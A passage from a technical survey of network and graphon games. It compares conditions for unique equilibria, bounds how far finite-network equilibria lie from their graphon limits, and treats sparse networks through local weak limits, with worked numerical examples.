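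Lacker and Soret extended the Lasry–Lions condition to graphon games by treating a player's type as part of the player's position, so that m becomes a joint distribution of types and positions. Their uniqueness theorem also assumes that each player has one optimal strategy and that the cost of steering is separate from the effect of the population. In one of their examples, players gain by ending up far from their local aggregate, and the condition holds if W has no negative eigenvalue. The linear game has the same requirement under substitutes, because every product βλ must be zero or negative.

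### A dense network and a sparse one

*Convergence rates of random-order best-response dynamics in public good games on networks* (Misiak and Dziubiński, 2026) restates a theorem that Bramoullé, Kranton and D'Amours published in 2014. Each player's best response is 1 − δ × (sum of neighbours' actions), or 0 if that is negative, where δ is the strength of a link. The equilibrium is unique if δ × |λ_min| is below 1, where λ_min is the lowest eigenvalue of the adjacency matrix. If the product is above 1, there is an equilibrium in which at least one player chooses 0.

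The response 1 − 2z fits this form with δ = 2/d_i. When degrees differ, we can approximate δ by 2 divided by the mean degree. Everyone choosing 1/3 is an equilibrium on any network without isolated players, and we want to know whether there are others.

The first example is an Erdős–Rényi graph with 1,000 players and p = 0.1. The mean degree is about 100, so δ is about 0.02. The random part of the adjacency matrix has a norm of about 2√(np(1 − p)), or 19, by the result of Benaych-Georges and colleagues. The average part has no eigenvalue far below zero, so the lowest eigenvalue of the whole matrix is about −19. The product of δ and the size of that eigenvalue is about 0.38, so the equilibrium is unique.

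Players' degrees vary around the mean, but not enough to change the result. For substitutes, Parise and Ozdaglar's version of the theorem allows each player a different response strength, and its condition depends only on the strongest. The least connected of the 1,000 players has about 70 neighbours, so that player's link strength is 2/70, which raises the product to 0.54.

If every player in a very large population has exactly four neighbours, chosen at random, then δ is exactly 1/2 and the graph's lowest eigenvalue is close to −2√3, or −3.46. The product of δ and the eigenvalue's absolute value is about 1.73, so an equilibrium with at least one inactive player exists alongside the one in which everyone chooses 1/3. With d random neighbours each, the product is 4√(d − 1)/d, which falls below 1 only when d reaches 15.

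Misiak and Dziubiński also study which equilibria are stable under small disturbances when players revise one at a time in random order. If every inactive player would strictly lose by becoming active, the equilibrium is stable exactly when the product is below 1 for the network among active players only. On the Erdős–Rényi graph everyone is active, and near the equilibrium each round of 1,000 revisions eventually cuts the distance to it by about 46%. On the 4-regular graph, the equilibrium in which everyone chooses 1/3 is unstable.

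The criterion also restricts the stable equilibria on the 4-regular graph. A player and four neighbours who are not linked to one another form a star, whose lowest eigenvalue is −2. If all five are active, the product is already 1, and adding active players can't lower it. A large random 4-regular graph has few triangles, so almost every active player must have at least one inactive neighbour. Since each inactive player has only four neighbours, at least about a fifth of the population is inactive in any stable equilibrium to which the criterion applies. For stronger links (δ above about 0.618), Misiak and Dziubiński show that the active players in a stable equilibrium form separate groups in which everyone is linked to everyone else. In a network with few triangles, nearly all of these groups are pairs or single players.

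### Comparing the conditions

In the linear game on an undirected network, the conditions differ only in the values of βλ they allow. Each is sufficient but not necessary for uniqueness, and the fourth column gives a game that violates the condition but still has only one equilibrium.

| Condition | What it assumes | Linear game | Unique equilibrium it misses | Do repeated best responses converge? | Does it survive sampling? |
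|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contraction | Feedback weaker than one-for-one, in either direction | βλ between −1 and 1 | 1 − 2z with four players, all linked | Yes, together or in turn | Yes, on every network, for neighbour averages with β between −1 and 1 |
| Strongly monotone operator | Interval actions, smooth costs, and marginal costs that resist any joint move | βλ below 1 | β = 1.5 with widely spread a | Not always | On dense networks, once sampling error is smaller than the margin α |
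| Lasry–Lions | Actions cost more as more people choose them | βλ at most 0 | β = 0.5 with one aggregate | Not always | No, although the equilibrium may still be unique |
| Displacement | Convex own costs and the monotone-operator condition for distributions | β below 1, with one aggregate | β = 1.5 with widely spread a | Not always | Yes, if everyone is linked and n is large enough |

A unique equilibrium does not guarantee that play converges to it. With the response 1 − 2z, players on the Erdős–Rényi graph can cycle between 0 and 1 if they all revise at once, even though the equilibrium is unique. If they revise in turn, each revision raises the potential and play converges. Parise and Ozdaglar show that in directed games without a potential, play can fail to converge under strong monotonicity even when players take turns. It still converges if own costs are quadratic and players move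 continuously towards their best responses.

In the linear game, the Lasry–Lions condition rules out negative eigenvalues, so it fails on any sampled network that has links but no self-links. The eigenvalues of such a network add up to zero and at least one is positive, so at least one is negative. The monotone-operator condition has a margin that allows small negative eigenvalues. Replacing a graphon with a sampled network moves each eigenvalue by at most the norm of the difference between the two, and for dense networks this norm tends to zero as the network grows.

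How large n must be depends on β. In the limit of the Erdős–Rényi graphs with p = 0.1, every eigenvalue other than 1 is zero, so the game has one solution however strong the substitutes are. With 1,000 players, the lowest eigenvalue of the averaging matrix is about −0.19, and the condition holds only for β above about −5.3. At β = −6 and a = 1, the network has the expected equilibrium, in which everyone plays 1/7, and at least one other, in which at least one player is inactive. With a million players, the condition holds down to about β = −167.

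Very slow growth in degrees creates another difficulty, because it can leave a finite network with many equilibria. Lacker and Soret work with the *cut norm*, which compares the number of links between any two groups of players with the number the graphon predicts. In this norm, Erdős–Rényi graphs with link weights divided by p converge to the constant graphon whenever the mean degree grows without bound. But if the mean degree grows only like 0.4 log n, some pairs of players are linked only to each other, and the number of these isolated pairs grows with n. In a population of a million, the mean degree is then 5.5 and there are about 44 isolated pairs. With the response 1 − 2z, each pair has three equilibria, so the network has at least 3⁴⁴. These pairs contain fewer than one player in 10,000, so their actions barely change the population average.

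## What the fixed point says about a finite dense network

A solution of m = Φ(m) describes an infinite population, while any network that a researcher can study is finite. Three separate claims connect the two:

1. If players in a large network choose the actions they would choose in a limit equilibrium, hardly anyone can gain much by deviating.
2. If equilibria of larger and larger networks converge to a profile, that profile is an equilibrium of the limit game.
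3. Close to every equilibrium of the limit game, a large network has an exact equilibrium.

Low regret is the easiest of these to prove, but it does not locate the exact equilibria. For example, everyone choosing 0.9 can have tiny regret in a game whose only equilibrium is everyone choosing 0.5. Convergence to limit equilibria restricts where the exact equilibria can be, but the limit game may have extra equilibria that no finite network has. Ruling this out requires the claim that finite networks have exact equilibria near the limit equilibrium.

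If the limit has just one equilibrium, the last two claims nearly coincide. If every finite network has an equilibrium, as in the linear game, and all these equilibria approach the limit equilibrium as n grows, then every large network has an exact equilibrium close to it. The hard cases are games whose limit has several equilibria.

### How far apart the two equilibria are

In the linear game on a dense Erdős–Rényi graph, with β between 0 and 1, let m* be the solution of m = Φ(m) and let x* be the limit profile, in which each player i chooses b(a_i, m*). On the actual network, the average action of i's neighbours at x* is z_i(x*) instead of m*, so i's action differs from i's best response by at most β|z_i(x*) − m*|.

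The earlier bound D ≤ δ/(1 − k), where δ is the miss and k the strength of feedback, applies here with k = β. It also holds for root-mean-square values if we weight players by degree, and in a dense graph these weights are nearly equal. Let ε be the root-mean-square averaging error at x*, the typical distance between z_i(x*) and m*. (This ε is not a bound on regret.) Then δ is at most βε, and the root-mean-square distance D between x and x* satisfies

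D ≤ βε/(1 − β).

At β = 0.5 the factor β/(1 − β) is 1, so the distance is at most the averaging error. The matrix-norm bound on that error holds for every profile. With p = 0.1, the bound is about 0.19 for n = 1,000 and 0.006 for n = 1,000,000.

These figures are for the worst possible profile, but x* does not depend on the links, so its averaging error is ordinary sampling error. If β = 0.5, half the players have a = 0.2 and the other half have a = 0.4, then in the limit the first half choose 0.5 and the second half choose 0.7. In this example, ε is about 0.0095 for 1,000 players and 0.0003 for a million.

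Even 0.0095 is too large an estimate of the distance. The factor 1/(1 − β) applies when all the neighbour averages are wrong in the same direction, because players then push one another further that way. Chance differences between neighbourhoods have different signs and mostly cancel in the next round of averaging, so feedback adds almost nothing and D is about 0.5 × 0.0095, or 0.0048.

The full factor does apply to errors that all players share. If the a_i are independent draws, their mean in a population of 1,000 typically differs from 0.3 by about 0.003, which shifts the average of x* by the same amount. Players respond by changing their actions by half that amount, and feedback then doubles the response to 0.003. The response after feedback would be nine times the initial error at β = 0.9 and 99 times at β = 0.99.

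A small root-mean-square distance still allows a few players to be far from their limit actions. If D is 0.01, up to 1% of players could be 0.1 away. But the same bound also holds for the largest difference. Among 1,000 players, the largest sampling error is usually between three and four standard deviations, or roughly 0.03 in the example, so no player's equilibrium action is further than that from the limit.

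With strong substitutes the contraction argument fails, but the margin α of the monotone-operator condition can replace 1 − β. The limit profile x* is an exact equilibrium of a slightly different game on the same network, in which each a_i changes by β(m* − z_i(x*)). The root-mean-square size of these changes is |β|ε, and the equilibrium moves by at most 1/α times as much, so

D ≤ |β|ε/α.

With β = −2, p = 0.1 and 1,000 players, α is about 0.62, so D is at most about 3.2ε.

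### Networks sampled from a graphon

Parise and Ozdaglar prove a similar bound for general payoffs and graphons. Each player has a personal parameter θ, such as a_i in the linear game. Their theorem on sampled networks makes four assumptions:

- The payoff has a continuous derivative and is strongly concave in the player's own action, with constant α_U. The marginal payoff changes by at most ℓ_U times the change in the aggregate and ℓ_θ times the change in θ.
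- All players have the same set of permitted actions, which is closed, convex and bounded.
- Feedback is weak: (ℓ_U/α_U) × λ_max(W) < 1, where λ_max(W) is the largest eigenvalue of the graphon.
- The interval of types divides into finitely many pieces. Within these pieces, and on the rectangles they form, θ and W change at most in proportion to the distance between types. The parameter θ is also bounded.

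In the linear game α_U is 1 and ℓ_U is |β|. The aggregate here is the sum of neighbours' actions divided by n.

The first step compares the graphon W with any other graphon W̃, and the parameters θ with any other θ̃. If s_max is the largest permitted action, the distance between the equilibrium under W and *any* equilibrium under W̃ is at most

[ℓ_U s_max × ‖W − W̃‖ + ℓ_θ × ‖θ − θ̃‖] / (α_U − ℓ_U λ_max(W)).

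Here ‖W − W̃‖ is the operator norm, the counterpart of the matrix norm. A finite network can be written as a graphon that is constant on small squares, so W̃ can be the sampled network. For the linear game on an Erdős–Rényi graph, rescaled to neighbour averages, the first term is again βε/(1 − β), where ε is the matrix-norm bound.

The second step is to show that sampled networks approach W in this norm. The resulting theorem has two parts. With probability 1, the equilibria of the sampled networks converge to the graphon equilibrium in root-mean-square distance. Also, for any δ between 0 and 1/e, with probability at least 1 − 2δ/n, that distance is at most a constant times

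(log(n²/δ)/n)^(1/4).

The theorem doesn't specify the constant, so it doesn't guarantee any particular distance for a network of 1,000 players. With δ = 1/e, the expression is 0.35 for 1,000 players and 0.07 for a million. It shrinks by a factor of about five over that range, while the sampling error in the linear game shrinks by a factor of 32.

The slow rate comes from jumps between communities. To compare a network with a graphon, Parise and Ozdaglar sort the players by type and give each an equal slice of the interval from 0 to 1. Suppose two groups of equal expected size choose 0.5 and 0.7. In a sample of 1,000, one group is typically about 16 players larger than expected, so 1.6% of the interval contains players from the wrong group. The actions there are off by 0.2, which alone gives a root-mean-square distance of 0.2 × √0.016, or 0.025. That is about five times the 0.0048 in the linear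 game, even though no player's action has changed. The mislabelled share shrinks like 1/√n, so this distance shrinks like n^(−1/4). If W and θ have no jumps, the error is of order √(log n/n).

This kind of closeness does not guarantee low regret. Parise and Ozdaglar note that a further argument is needed to show that the graphon profile is an ε-Nash equilibrium of the sampled game, and they give one under additional regularity assumptions. Carmona and colleagues prove that, in their static graphon games, finite equilibria converge to the graphon equilibrium and graphon strategies give ε-Nash equilibria in finite networks.

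### Slower-growing degrees, neighbour averages and games over time

When a network comes directly from a graphon, the number of neighbours grows in proportion to n. The published version of Parise and Ozdaglar's theorem also covers slower growth. Each pair is linked with probability κ_n W(t_i, t_j), where κ_n may tend to zero, and the sum of neighbours' actions is divided by κ_n n, since dividing by n would make the aggregate vanish. The limit game stays the same. The theorem requires κ_n n to grow faster than log n, and with probability at least 1 − 2δ_n the distance is at most a constant times

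(log(n/δ_n)/n)^(1/4) + (log(n/δ_n)/(κ_n n))^(1/2).

Here δ_n is at most 1/e and must not shrink too fast for the second term to vanish. That term measures the noise from having fewer links. If we ignore constants and treat δ_n as fixed, it exceeds the first term when players have fewer than about √(n log n) neighbours, or roughly 3,700 in a population of a million.

Neighbour averages need another condition, because dividing by a player's degree magnifies errors when the degree is small. Parise and Ozdaglar (2023), in *Supplement to “Graphon Games”*, assume that every type is linked to at least a share d_min of the population. This excludes the street graphon, where players at the ends have no neighbours. Their condition for uniqueness becomes (ℓ_U/α_U) × λ_max(W)/d_min < 1, which can be much stricter than necessary. In the school with two groups, λ_max(W) is 0.60 and minority students are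 linked to 27.5% of the school, so the condition requires |β| below 0.45, although the direct contraction argument works for any |β| below 1. Their convergence proof for neighbour averages also assumes a graphon without jumps, which excludes block models with more than one group.

Neuman and Tuschmann (2025), in *Stochastic Graphon Games with Interventions*, also prove convergence for a broad class of games in which players choose plans that unfold over time. Payoffs in these games can depend on the whole history, not only the current state. They give explicit convergence rates for networks that approach a graphon in the cut norm and for networks sampled from one. Their aggregate divides the sum of neighbours' actions by n, so the extension with κ_n is the relevant one when degrees grow more slowly than n.

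None of these rates shows whether the limit is accurate enough in a network of realistic size. Parise and Ozdaglar tested this in simulations with four communities and average degrees between 18.5 and 24.9. In the simulations, a planner has a fixed budget for raising players' a_i and wants to maximise their average payoff. The two compared several plans with dividing the budget equally, using 80 networks of each size.

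| Players | Gain from a plan based on the full network | Gain from a plan based on the graphon |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 25.6% | 22.8% |
| 600 | 23.0% | 20.8% |
| 1,200 | not computed | 20.6% |

The graphon plan achieved about nine tenths of the possible gain at both network sizes where the comparison is available. To estimate the graphon, the simulated planner asked only 10% of the players how many neighbours they had in each community. With 300 players, however, the gain from the graphon plan ranged from 5.6% to 59.7% across individual networks.

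A researcher can also use the limit to estimate how strongly players influence one another without observing any links. If the graphon and the a_i are known, the researcher can choose the β whose graphon equilibrium is closest to the observed actions. Parise and Ozdaglar show that in the linear game with complements and no upper limit on actions, the error in this estimate is at most 4D divided by the root-mean-square aggregate. With a distance D of 0.01 and an aggregate of 0.6, the error is at most 0.07. An estimate with that error is useful if β is around 0.5, but it can't reliably distinguish a β of 0.05 from zero.

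### When the limit has several equilibria

If the graphon equilibrium is not unique, the finite equilibria have no single profile to approach. In *Graphon Games with Multiple Equilibria*, Rokade and Parise prove that, with probability 1, every convergent sequence of Nash equilibria of games on networks sampled from a graphon converges to a graphon equilibrium, and every graphon equilibrium is the limit of ε-Nash equilibria of the sampled games.

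Otsuka proves similar results without sampling. All players share one convex and suitably compact set of actions, and payoffs are continuous in a player's own action and the aggregate. A sequence of network games converges to a graphon game if the number of players grows without bound and both the networks, written as functions on the square, and the payoff functions converge *almost everywhere*, meaning at all points except a set of total size zero. For any profile f of the graphon game, three statements are then equivalent:

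- f is a Nash equilibrium of the graphon game.
- For at least one sequence of network games that converges to the graphon game, some asymptotic Nash equilibrium converges to f.
- For every such sequence, some asymptotic Nash equilibrium converges to f.

Asymptotic equilibrium here means the share version.

To prove that limits are equilibria, suppose some type could gain 0.1 by deviating from the limit profile. Since actions, aggregates and payoffs all converge, the corresponding player in a large enough network could gain at least 0.05. But when ε_n is below 0.05, at most a share ε_n of players can gain that much, and this share tends to zero. The types that could gain 0.1 in the limit therefore have total size zero. The same argument works for any other positive gain.

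Both papers consider only convergent sequences of equilibria, but some sequences do not converge. If players are indifferent between two actions, the group that chooses the higher action can change from one network size to the next, even when the average stays the same. For a single aggregate, this restriction is harmless because the average action in every equilibrium on a large dense Erdős–Rényi graph nearly solves m = Φ(m), whether or not the profiles converge.

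### Why a sampled network does not converge almost everywhere

Otsuka's notion of convergence excludes most sampled networks. For example, Erdős–Rényi graphs with p = 0.1 have a graphon that equals 0.1 everywhere. A sampled network takes only the values 0 and 1, so it differs from the graphon by 0.1 or 0.9 at every point, and the average difference stays at about 0.18 however large n is. The same problem arises wherever link probabilities lie strictly between 0 and 1.

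The theorem applies if the two players in every pair influence each other with strength 0.1, but not if a tenth of the pairs are linked with strength 1. Otsuka acknowledges that this convergence differs from convergence in the cut metric, which is used in graph limit theory, but says the cut metric is hard to combine with payoffs and strategies.

But players respond to averages over many links, in which the zeros and ones largely offset each other. The operator norm and the cut norm measure differences after this kind of averaging. In the operator norm, the same Erdős–Rényi graphs do converge to their graphon. If the profiles converge in root-mean-square distance and the networks converge in operator norm, the aggregates also converge in root-mean-square distance. When actions are single numbers, this is enough for Otsuka's argument about limits, because a subsequence of the aggregates then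 converges for almost every type.

Otsuka's theorem involves no probability and allows more general actions, but Rokade and Parise's theorem is the relevant one for a randomly drawn network of friendships.

### Are there exact equilibria nearby?

Otsuka left open in 2025 whether every graphon equilibrium is the limit of exact Nash equilibria for at least one sequence of network games. A researcher with a sampled network needs this to hold for randomly sampled networks, since a specially constructed sequence may look nothing like them. That stronger statement is false in general. For example, in the game where players want to match as many others as possible and cannot randomise, an even split is a limit equilibrium, but no finite population has an exact equilibrium near it.

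El Kaissi (2026), in *Strategic Repayment on Graphons*, gives a partial answer for a game between banks. Each bank chooses what share of its debts to other banks to repay early. It keeps its remaining cash in case it needs money before the rest of the debts fall due. Suppose a bank owes 1 in total, starts with cash e, is owed z̄ by other banks and receives z from them early. It wants a reserve of h if everyone pays it in full, and ν more for each unit that fails to arrive. Its best response is

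e + z − h − ν(z̄ − z), cut off at 0 and 1.

Repayments are strategic complements, because each unit a bank fails to receive reduces its own payment by 1 + ν. In one of El Kaissi's numerical cases, e = 0.72, h = 0.2, ν = 1.15 and z̄ = 0.9. If all indebted banks repay a share u of their debt, the target is 1.935u − 0.515. This gives three equilibria: a complete freeze, full repayment, and one in which every indebted bank repays about 55%.

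In the sampled networks, each bank splits its debts among its creditors at random, around shares that the graphon determines. A parameter γ controls how closely the split follows these shares. When a bank has many possible creditors, its debts are about as concentrated as if it owed equal amounts to γ + 1 of them. If γ grows without bound as n grows, with probability 1 every equilibrium of the sampled network approaches the set of graphon equilibria. This result does not assume that the equilibria converge, unlike those of Otsuka and of Rokade and Parise.

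Under the same condition on γ, exact equilibria of the sampled networks converge to a given graphon equilibrium if it satisfies two further conditions:

- **Strict margins:** There is some η > 0 such that banks that repay nothing have targets of at most −η, banks that repay everything have targets of at least 1 + η, and all others repay between η and 1 − η.
- **An invertible interior equation:** Consider only the banks that repay part of their debts. The operator that turns changes in their repayments into changes in their targets must not have 1 as an eigenvalue.

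If every graphon equilibrium satisfies both conditions, then for large n every equilibrium of the finite network game is close to a graphon equilibrium, and vice versa.

### Why both conditions are needed

The linear game with identical players and one aggregate shows what can go wrong. The best response is a + βm, cut off at 0 and 1. Sampling always disturbs the equation a little. For instance, the average a in the sample may be slightly too high. The table shows what happens to four limit equilibria when a rises by 0.001.

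| β | a | Limit equilibrium | Strict margins? | Slope among interior players | After the rise in a |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.1 | 0 | Yes, the target is −0.1 | No interior players | Stays at 0 |
| 2 | −0.1 | 0.1 | Yes | 2 | Moves to 0.099 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | No, the target is exactly 0 | No interior players | Disappears, leaving only 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | Yes | 1 | Disappears, leaving only 1 |

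In the third row, players at 0 are exactly at the threshold for acting. A rise of 0.001 in a makes them all act slightly, and feedback then raises their actions to 1. With a strict margin, small changes in the targets leave everyone at 0.

In the fourth row, everyone is well away from the limits, but a common change in all the actions changes all the targets by the same amount. A small shift in the targets can then leave no solution away from the limits, just as the equation m = m + 0.001 has no solution. El Kaissi gives the example of a closed group of banks in which ν = 0, e = h and every bank is owed exactly what it owes. Every common repayment share is an equilibrium, but after a small uniform fall in cash, the freeze is the only equilibrium.

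The same failure can occur at a tipping point. In the game with thresholds and κ = 8, the low solution disappears when c falls to about 0.367, where Φ touches the diagonal and so has slope 1. If 1,000 players draw their thresholds at random, the share who would act at that solution is about 0.011 above or below Φ. Some populations then have a low equilibrium and others have none, and this uncertainty remains in larger populations.

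In the second row, the slope is 2, so repeated best responses move away from 0.1, yet an exact equilibrium still exists nearby. El Kaissi's proof covers this case because it does not require players to converge to the equilibrium. Strict margins keep the banks at 0 and 1 in place, so near the equilibrium only the other banks react, and their reactions are linear. Because the interior equation is invertible, we can solve for the change in their repayments that a small disturbance requires. A version of Schauder's theorem then gives an exact equilibrium in a small ball around the limit profile. With one aggregate and slope k, the change is the disturbance divided by |1 − k|. The factor 1/|1 − k| corresponds to 1/(1 − β) in the contraction bound, but also allows slopes above 1.

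The linear game also has clipped linear responses, and dense sampled networks approach their graphons in operator norm, so the proof should apply to that game with few changes. However, El Kaissi states the theorem only for the repayment game, and the theorem does not cover general payoffs or actions restricted to 0 and 1.

El Kaissi tested the case with three equilibria on 48 simulated networks for each size and choice of γ. With γ = 4n, both the freeze and full repayment were exact equilibria in 38 of the 48 networks with 64 banks, and in all 48 at every larger size. All 160 networks tested for the middle equilibrium had an equilibrium in which every indebted bank repaid part of its debts.

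With more concentrated debts (γ = 12) and 4,096 banks, however, the limit predicted average repayment accurately but could be far off for individual banks. The lowest and highest equilibria had median average repayments of 0.2% and 99.8%, close to their limits of 0 and 100%, but in a typical network at least one bank was more than 24 percentage points away from its limit action.

### Dispersion that does not shrink

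With a fixed γ, the average itself can also be wrong, even when the limit has one equilibrium and there is no feedback. El Kaissi's example has three groups of equal size. Banks owe money to dealers, dealers owe money to clients, and clients owe nothing. Each bank and dealer owes 1. Banks always repay in full, while each dealer repays whatever it receives, up to 1.

In the limit every dealer receives exactly 1, so everyone repays in full. In a sampled network, dealers receive 1 on average, but the variance of their receipts is about 1/(γ + 1), however many banks there are. A dealer that receives 0.5 repays 0.5, while one that receives 1.5 repays only 1. Together they receive 2, as two dealers in the limit would, but repay only 1.5. Without the cap at 1, the shortfalls and surpluses would cancel and the average repayment would match the limit.

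When γ = 1, a typical bank's debts are about as concentrated as if it had two equal creditors. Dealers then repay early, on average, 28 percentage points less of their debt than the limit predicts. Because they owe half of all the debt, early repayment across the whole network is 14.04 percentage points below the predicted 100%. All debts are still paid in full at the later date.

This shortfall remains as n tends to infinity, and all three claims fail. If everyone repaid in full, as in the limit equilibrium, a fixed share of dealers would regret it. The average repayment in the finite equilibria converges to about 86%, which is not the average in any equilibrium of the limit game. No exact equilibrium approaches full repayment. When γ is large, the shortfall is about 0.2/√γ, or 2 percentage points at γ = 100 and 1 at γ = 400. Adding banks therefore helps only if each bank's receipts also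 come to depend on more and more debtors, none of which matters much on its own.

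## Networks in which each player has few neighbours

In a sparse network, neighbour averages keep fluctuating however large the population is. If the best response is curved, these fluctuations do not cancel in the population average, which stays away from the solution of m = Φ(m) at every network size.

Suppose each player observes four others, picked at random, and either acts or does not. Player i acts if a private cost, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, is at most 0.2 + 0.5z², where z is the share of the four observed players who act. Links run one way, so being observed has no effect on a player. If everybody faced z = m, the share who act would solve

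m = 0.2 + 0.5m²,

which gives m = 0.225. But z can only be 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1. If the four observed players act independently, each with probability m, then z has variance m(1 − m)/4, and the mean of z² is m² plus this variance. The correct equation is therefore

m = 0.2 + 0.5[m² + m(1 − m)/4],

and its solution is 0.257, about 14% higher. The gap shrinks roughly in proportion to the number of players observed:

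| Players observed | Share who act |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.400 |
| 2 | 0.296 |
| 4 | 0.257 |
| 10 | 0.237 |
| 100 | 0.227 |
| Growing without bound | 0.225 |

The sign of the error depends on the curvature of the response. If the response is the concave function 0.2 + 0.5√z instead of 0.2 + 0.5z², the share falls from 0.581 in the dense limit to 0.559 when each player observes four others. If the response is the linear function 0.2 + 0.5z, the share is 0.4 regardless of how many others each player observes.

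Following the mean-field strategy would also leave regret that does not vanish as the network grows. If every player acts exactly when their cost is at most 0.225, average regret is about 0.0025 with a thousand players or a billion. Most of it comes from players who stay out although two or three of the players they observe turn out to act.

### Why the direction of links matters

The corrected equation assumes that the four observed players act independently, which is nearly true. A player observes 4 others, who observe 16 more, who observe 64 more. In a population of a million, the chance that any player appears twice among these 84 and the starting player is below 0.4%. The four branches therefore almost never meet or lead back to the starting player within a few steps. Since the costs are independent, the decisions that separate branches produce are independent too.

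Longer chains eventually meet, but this has little effect. Best responses rise with z here, so every equilibrium lies between two runs of repeated best responses, one starting with nobody acting and the other with everybody acting. After six rounds, the shares who act are 0.257 and 0.260, and each player's action depends only on players within six steps. As the network grows, the share who act in *every* equilibrium therefore approaches 0.257.

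If links run both ways, my neighbours observe me, so their actions depend partly on mine. On a tree, their actions become independent of one another again once we hold mine fixed. Dall'Asta uses this in *Coordination problems on networks revisited* to find the least and greatest equilibria. The least is calculated from the probability h that a neighbour acts when I do not, and the greatest from the probability g that a neighbour acts when I do.

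On a random network where everyone has exactly four neighbours, the same response gives

h = 0.2 + 0.5 × E[(K/4)²], where K counts the active players among the neighbour's three other neighbours.

Each of the three acts with probability h, so h = 0.232. The equation for g has K + 1 in place of K, because I am active too, and gives g = 0.355. The share of the population that acts is 24.9% in the least equilibrium and 29.1% in the greatest. The mean-field value of 22.5% is below this range, so it is not the average in any equilibrium of a large network of this kind.

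The extra equilibria come from small groups. Suppose two linked players each have a cost of 0.22, and none of their other neighbours ever acts. Each acts if the other does, since 0.2 + 0.5 × (1/4)² is 0.231, and otherwise stays out. The number of such pairs in a large network is proportional to n, and in each pair both players can act or both can stay out without affecting the other pairs. The number of equilibria therefore grows exponentially with n.

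If players knew only that they had four neighbours, as in the Bayesian game, they would respond to the expected value of z², and 25.7% of them would act. The Bayesian equilibrium thus gives the right average for one-way links, but for two-way links it gives only one value within the possible range.

### The local weak limit

Both calculations replaced a large network with a tree. The *local weak limit* generalizes this step by describing the part of a large network within k links of a player chosen uniformly at random. If, for every k, the share of players with each possible surrounding converges as the network grows, the limit is a random network with one marked player, the *root*, whose surroundings have the limiting shares as their probabilities.

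Around any player, a long ring looks like an infinite line. A random network in which everyone has D neighbours looks like an infinite tree with the same number of neighbours per player, because most of its loops are long. An Erdős–Rényi graph with a mean degree of 5 converges to a random tree in which the root has a Poisson number of neighbours with mean 5, and each neighbour has a further Poisson number with the same mean.

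The limit can be much simpler than the networks that approach it. Neuman and Tuschmann (2026), in *Potential Games on Unimodular Random Graphs*, count the distinct positions in a square grid. Two players hold the same position if some symmetry of the grid carries one to the other. A grid of 100 × 100 players has 1,275 positions, because a player's position depends on its distances from the edges. As the grid grows, players near an edge become a vanishing share of the population, so the limit is an infinite grid, which has only one position.

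To describe a game, we label each player with a personal parameter, such as a_i in the linear game, and with their equilibrium action. A local weak limit with these labels gives the share of players whose actions fall in any given range and how the actions of linked players vary together. The mean-field equation for one group gives only a single average, which determines the action of each type.

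A random network with a root can arise this way only if the root is a typical player. The network must then satisfy the *mass-transport principle*: if each player sends amounts to others by a rule that depends only on positions in the network, the expected amount the root sends equals the expected amount it receives. Networks that satisfy this principle are called *unimodular*.

### Players who try to stay near their neighbours

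Lacker and Soret solve their game almost explicitly on some sparse networks. Each player's position drifts randomly, with variance σ² per unit of time, and the player can steer it. At the final time T, each player incurs a penalty of c/2 times the squared distance between their position and their neighbours' average position.

The solution requires a *transitive* network, one that looks the same from every player, such as a ring or a torus (a grid whose opposite edges are joined). The network then affects the distribution of a player's position only through the eigenvalues of the neighbour-averaging matrix. If these eigenvalues concentrate at zero as the network grows, the mean-field limit holds.

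On a network where everyone has d neighbours, the eigenvalues concentrate at zero exactly when d grows without bound. This is because the mean of their squares is the probability that a two-step random walk returns to its starting point, which is 1/d. Lacker and Soret show that the errors in the variance and in the average cost are then at most a constant divided by d.

With c, T and σ all equal to 1, a player's final position has variance 0.50 in the mean-field limit. On a long ring, Lacker and Soret's formula gives 0.59, and the expected cost rises from 0.35 to 0.39. The mean position is the same in both cases because the best responses are linear, so sparse links increase only the spread. Lacker and Soret also prove that no sequence of transitive networks has a limiting variance below the mean-field value.

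| Networks | Mean-field limit |
|---|---|
| Transitive, degree growing without bound | Holds |
| Ring | Fails, and the eigenvalue formula replaces it |
| Torus of fixed dimension | Fails, but the variance is closer to the mean-field value in higher dimensions |
| Erdős–Rényi, mean degree growing without bound | Mean-field strategies have vanishing average regret |
| Erdős–Rényi, mean degree fixed | The regret bound does not vanish, and the equilibrium is not known |
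| Random regular, degree fixed | The eigenvalues are known, but the theorem does not apply |

The last row is hard to apply to random networks because the proof of the eigenvalue formula uses exact symmetry. A large random regular network almost never has any symmetry, although nearly every player's surroundings look like the same tree. The formula may well hold for such a network too, but this proof doesn't show it.

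In equilibrium, each player's steering depends on the positions of all the others, because a player wants to end up near its neighbours, who want to end up near their own neighbours, and so on. This influence fades with distance. On the ring with all parameters equal to 1, the bound on the covariance between two players' positions is 0.023 at a distance of 10 links and 0.00004 at a distance of 20. Two randomly chosen players in a large sparse network are therefore almost independent because they are far apart, rather than because each has many neighbours, as in a dense network.

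Averaging can still work on a sparse network if each node contains many players. In the 2026 paper *Mean Field Games*, every node of a ring or torus holds a large group of players, and the average positions of neighbouring groups affect each player's movement. In the limit of large groups, averaging removes the noise and leaves one aggregate per node. As the number of nodes grows, these aggregates become a smooth function of location that solves a differential equation. This model suits a chain of towns better than a network of friends, where each node is a single person.

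### When feedback is weaker than one-for-one

Lacker and Soret pointed out that there was no limit game for sparse networks that one could analyse without first solving the finite games. Neuman and Tuschmann supplied one in February 2026 for a broad class of payoffs, including games over time. The limit game has infinitely many players, each with finitely many neighbours. Its key condition is

ρ = ℓ_U/γ_U < 1.

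ρ is the ratio of feedback to concavity from Parise and Ozdaglar's theorem, with γ_U in place of α_U. In the linear game, it equals |β|. If ρ is below 1, the best-response map is a contraction, so there is exactly one equilibrium on every finite or infinite network in which each player has finitely many neighbours.

The contraction also makes the equilibrium local. Suppose that no action exceeds M in size. To approximate one player's action, keep only the players within k links and treat everyone outside as choosing 0. The central player's action in this smaller game differs from the true equilibrium action by at most

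2ρ^k M.

To see why, suppose we start both games with everyone at 0 and apply best responses k times. A player's action can affect only that player's neighbours in the next round, so the missing players have not yet affected the central player, whose action is the same in both games. In each game, this action is within ρ^k M of its equilibrium value, so the two equilibrium values differ by at most 2ρ^k M.

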